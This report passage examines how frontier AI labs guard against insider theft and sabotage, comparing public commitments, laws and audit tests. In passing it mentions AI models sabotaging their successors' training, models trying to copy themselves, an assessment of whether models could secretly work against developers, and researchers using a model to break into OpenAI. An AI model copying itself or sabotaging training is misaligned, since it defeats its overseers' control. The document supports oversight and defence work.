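Anthropic also promises a Risk Report every three to six months and will share the unredacted version with "regular-clearance" staff. The phrase implies that the company sorts its employees into clearance tiers, but it doesn't show what someone has to do to get a clearance. The policy has a new risk category, high-stakes sabotage, for models with enough access to sensitive assets to interfere with their successors' training, much as a human insider could tamper with a training pipeline.

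Anthropic says it will make a significant effort to match a competitor's protections if there is strong evidence that they are more effective at a similar cost. Such evidence will be hard to find for insider controls as long as companies keep the details private.

An outside party reviews each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedural commitments. The reviewer can confirm that a report came out on time without testing whether an engineer could copy the model weights. Williams and Freund welcome the added transparency but point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

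### OpenAI

OpenAI's June 2024 post about its research infrastructure describes two of the three controls more clearly than the company's later statements do. It introduces AccessManager, an internal tool that staff use to request access to sensitive systems. Access to storage that holds model weights needs approval from more than one person, and grants for sensitive systems expire unless renewed. The post doesn't give the length of a grant. A 90-day grant would leave access open far longer than a two-hour one, and staff might renew it out of habit.

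OpenAI also has a team for insider risk, and in 2025 it dismissed some of the members. Zafar reports this in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, citing The Information. The article gives no exact date but places the dismissals after January 2025, when the US government issued new export rules for model weights. OpenAI confirmed the changes and said it needed to adapt to a wider range of threats as it grew. Without knowing how many people left or who replaced them, outsiders can't tell whether the team became weaker.

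The programme continued in some form. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) mentions "insider-risk programs" alongside access controls, limits on outgoing data and monitoring, but doesn't describe any of them further.

Former employees give a less reassuring account. Some staff were raising security concerns before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, the republished Reuters investigation. They went to senior leaders and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. Three people said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, which employees often modified for their own work. OpenAI says it now reviews them regularly.

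#### The security sprints of 2026

The quarter of OpenAI's engineers who moved to security in August 2026 seem to have worked mainly on software flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence* describes a "security sprint", apparently the same effort, in which engineers used Codex to investigate possible vulnerabilities, reproduce them in isolated environments and prepare fixes. The Tribune calls them product engineers, while Reuters' source called them production engineers, so it isn't certain which staff took part.

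Fixing software flaws helps more against hijackers than against employees who already have access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that OpenAI also has AI models search its systems for possible attack paths, including excessive permissions. This search is more relevant to insiders, but someone still has to remove the excessive permissions, and the people who hold them may object.

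On 2 November 2026, after Reuters had asked about employees' concerns, OpenAI announced plans for another sprint, with researchers from the security firm Cathedral. They will use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could learn more about insider risk by also giving them an ordinary engineer's account and seeing what they can get access to.

In August 2026, OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main safety and security document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

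### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, proposed its own security levels. One level would stop anyone outside the core research group from accessing raw model weights alone, though Google could grant exceptions for business reasons. This was a plan for more capable models, not a description of existing practice. The February 2025 version referred to RAND's levels instead, and recommended level 2 for models that could substantially help with weapons of mass destruction and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. RAND excludes insider threats from level 2, so a lab could follow the level 2 recommendation without being able to stop a dishonest employee.

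Google has said more about how it protects its general computing systems. It presents one safeguard, Binary Authorization for Borg, as a defence against insiders. The system checks that software has been reviewed and authorised before it runs in Google's data centres. This could make sabotage harder if it also covers the training pipeline, but it wouldn't have stopped Linwei Ding from copying documents.

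Meta's February 2025 framework says the company would limit access to a model in its most dangerous category to a small number of experts. It would also protect the model against theft as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable, which leaves the company a lot of discretion. Meta has released the weights of many of its models, so nobody needs to steal those. A saboteur could still tamper with a model before its release, and the change would reach everybody who downloaded it.

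In August 2025 xAI said its security was good enough to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. Read literally, that includes a disgruntled employee, but the claim is too general to test without knowing which controls it depends on.

The table below gives dated public statements on each control. A dash means the table includes no statement, but a company may well use a control it hasn't described.

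| Company | Access tiers | Just-in-time access | Second-person approval | Session recording | Staff screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Implied by "regular-clearance" staff (February 2026) | Implied by its definition of sophisticated insiders (May 2025) | Described, for weights (May 2025) | Related goal: central records of development work (February 2026) | Promised under the EU code (2025) |
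| OpenAI | Described: separate code repositories with strict access (November 2026) | Described: grants that expire (June 2024) | Described, for weights (June 2024) | General monitoring only (December 2025) | Promised under the EU code (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Described by prosecutors: documents limited by job duties (2022–2023) | – | Proposed for more capable models (May 2024) | File and network logs, described by prosecutors (2022–2023) | Promised under the EU code (2025) |
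| Meta | Promised for its most dangerous models (February 2025) | – | – | – | – |
| xAI | – | – | – | – | Promised under the EU code (2025) |

### Which RAND level the companies meet

Published estimates of the companies' security levels rest on judgement, not inspections. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, puts its fictional leading lab at SL2 and working towards SL3. Kokotajlo had some inside knowledge from having worked at OpenAI. The Substack commentary cited earlier puts the leading companies one level higher, at roughly SL3.

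Anthropic's ASL-3 isn't the same as RAND's SL3. SL3 is meant to stop insiders with significant access, while ASL-3 excludes anyone who can reach systems that process weights from the threats it covers. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3. Williams and Freund report that Karnofsky says SL5 isn't currently possible.

Two intrusions in 2026 provide firmer evidence, although neither is known to have reached any model weights. In July, three Hacktron researchers used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI and reached its shared code repository. In late October, Cathedral, the firm OpenAI then hired, said it had broken into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. NDTV reports that Anthropic described the data as business contacts and basic user records, so the two accounts differ on how serious the breach was.

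ISL3 should withstand larger operations than Hacktron's appears to have been, so OpenAI was probably not protecting the insights in its shared repository at that level in July. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, and that work may be better protected. Both cases suggest that companies guard their weights more closely than their insights.

### What the law lets outsiders check

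#### The EU code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most specific insider provisions. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must define which attackers they intend to stop, and must include insiders. The listed measures include background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights. Companies must also review, at least every six months, who is authorised to access weights. The provisions also cover AI models that try to copy themselves or sabotage the company's work.

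The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets a company replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same aim. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories report to the EU's AI Office, but they have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. The AI Office may therefore learn details that the public doesn't, such as how a company screens its administrators.

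#### California and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification "by internal or external parties". That includes theft and sabotage by insiders. Companies may remove details to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company doesn't follow its own framework.

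The law does less to reveal thefts that have already happened. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If an engineer copied a model and sold it to a competitor, the company might never have to report it under this law.

Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. Their usefulness will depend partly on what the auditors measure. If they check each company against its own framework, a promise to "limit access appropriately" will be easy to keep, but a single log entry could show that a company broke a promise to end each grant of access to weight storage within four hours. Companies might respond by making their promises vaguer.

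#### The White House accord and outside assessors

The White House accord of September 2026 calls for an external auditor at each company, but nobody can enforce it in court. According to thezvi, OpenAI presents its November agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as part of meeting its commitments under the accord. Depending on the assessment, these groups can see source code, unreleased models and monitoring systems.

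The agreed assessments cover how models behave but not what employees can access. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. The blogger complains that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An auditor of insider controls would also need to check this.

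### What an auditor could measure

Anthropic and OpenAI already pay for ordinary security audits. Both have SOC 2 Type 2 reports, for which an outside auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. But the company chooses which systems to include, and an audit of the product that serves customers may leave out the cluster where researchers train models. An audit of insider risk should start with every system that holds model weights, including systems at cloud companies.

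#### Standing access

The auditor could add up all hours of privileged access in a week and calculate what share comes from standing access. Suppose the example lab moves 108 of its 120 administrators to just-in-time access and lets 12 keep their permanent rights. It could truthfully announce that 90 percent of administrators have no standing access. But the other 12 would hold 12 × 168 = 2,016 hours of access a week, compared with 120 hours from the lab's 60 two-hour grants. Standing access would still make up 94 percent of the total (2,016 ÷ 2,136).

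Counting hours of access is therefore better than counting people, and the total should include software accounts. The auditor should also ask how many grants the system approves automatically, because a lab could reduce the share of standing access to zero by letting administrators turn on their own access whenever they like.

#### Refused requests

The example lab handles about 3,120 access requests a year. If approvers refuse none, they may not be reading the requests. Refusals can also be rare because most staff ask only for what they need, and a high refusal rate may just mean that the request form is confusing. The auditor can't tell which explanation is right from the rate alone.

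Planting bad requests gives a clearer answer, provided there are enough of them. If approvers refuse all 20 planted requests, the true share of bad requests they approve could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). With 60 planted requests and no failures, the upper limit falls to about 5 percent. Approvers shouldn't know when they are being tested, and the system should cancel any access they grant in the test before anyone can use it.

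#### Other tests

| Test | How to run it | A worrying result at the example lab |
|---|---|---|
| People who can reach weights | Count everyone with digital or physical access to the machines, listing cloud staff separately | The cloud company can't give a number |
| Leavers | Compare each leaver's last day with the time every account closed | Any account that still works a week later |
| Missing recordings | Match every privileged grant in the year to a complete recording | 1 percent missing, or about 31 sessions |
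| Old evidence | Ask for one person's file-access log from 20 months ago | The lab has deleted it |
| Attempted theft | Give a tester an engineer's account and a file of random numbers the size of the model | The tester copies the file out before anyone responds |

The first test could narrow the dispute between Habryka and Karnofsky by replacing their guesses about cloud staff with a count. The fourth test is based on Ding's case, in which Google needed logs about 19 months old.

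A company can tidy up before an inspection, so the auditor should choose the dates and take the figures from a full year of logs. The people who run the access system shouldn't select the sample, since they could leave out their own accounts.

Most of the results would be safe to publish. Knowing that 3 percent of a lab's privileged access hours come from standing access doesn't help anyone break in. The exact number of people who can access the model weights might be slightly useful to a foreign intelligence service looking for someone to recruit, so a company could publish a range, such as 20 to 50.
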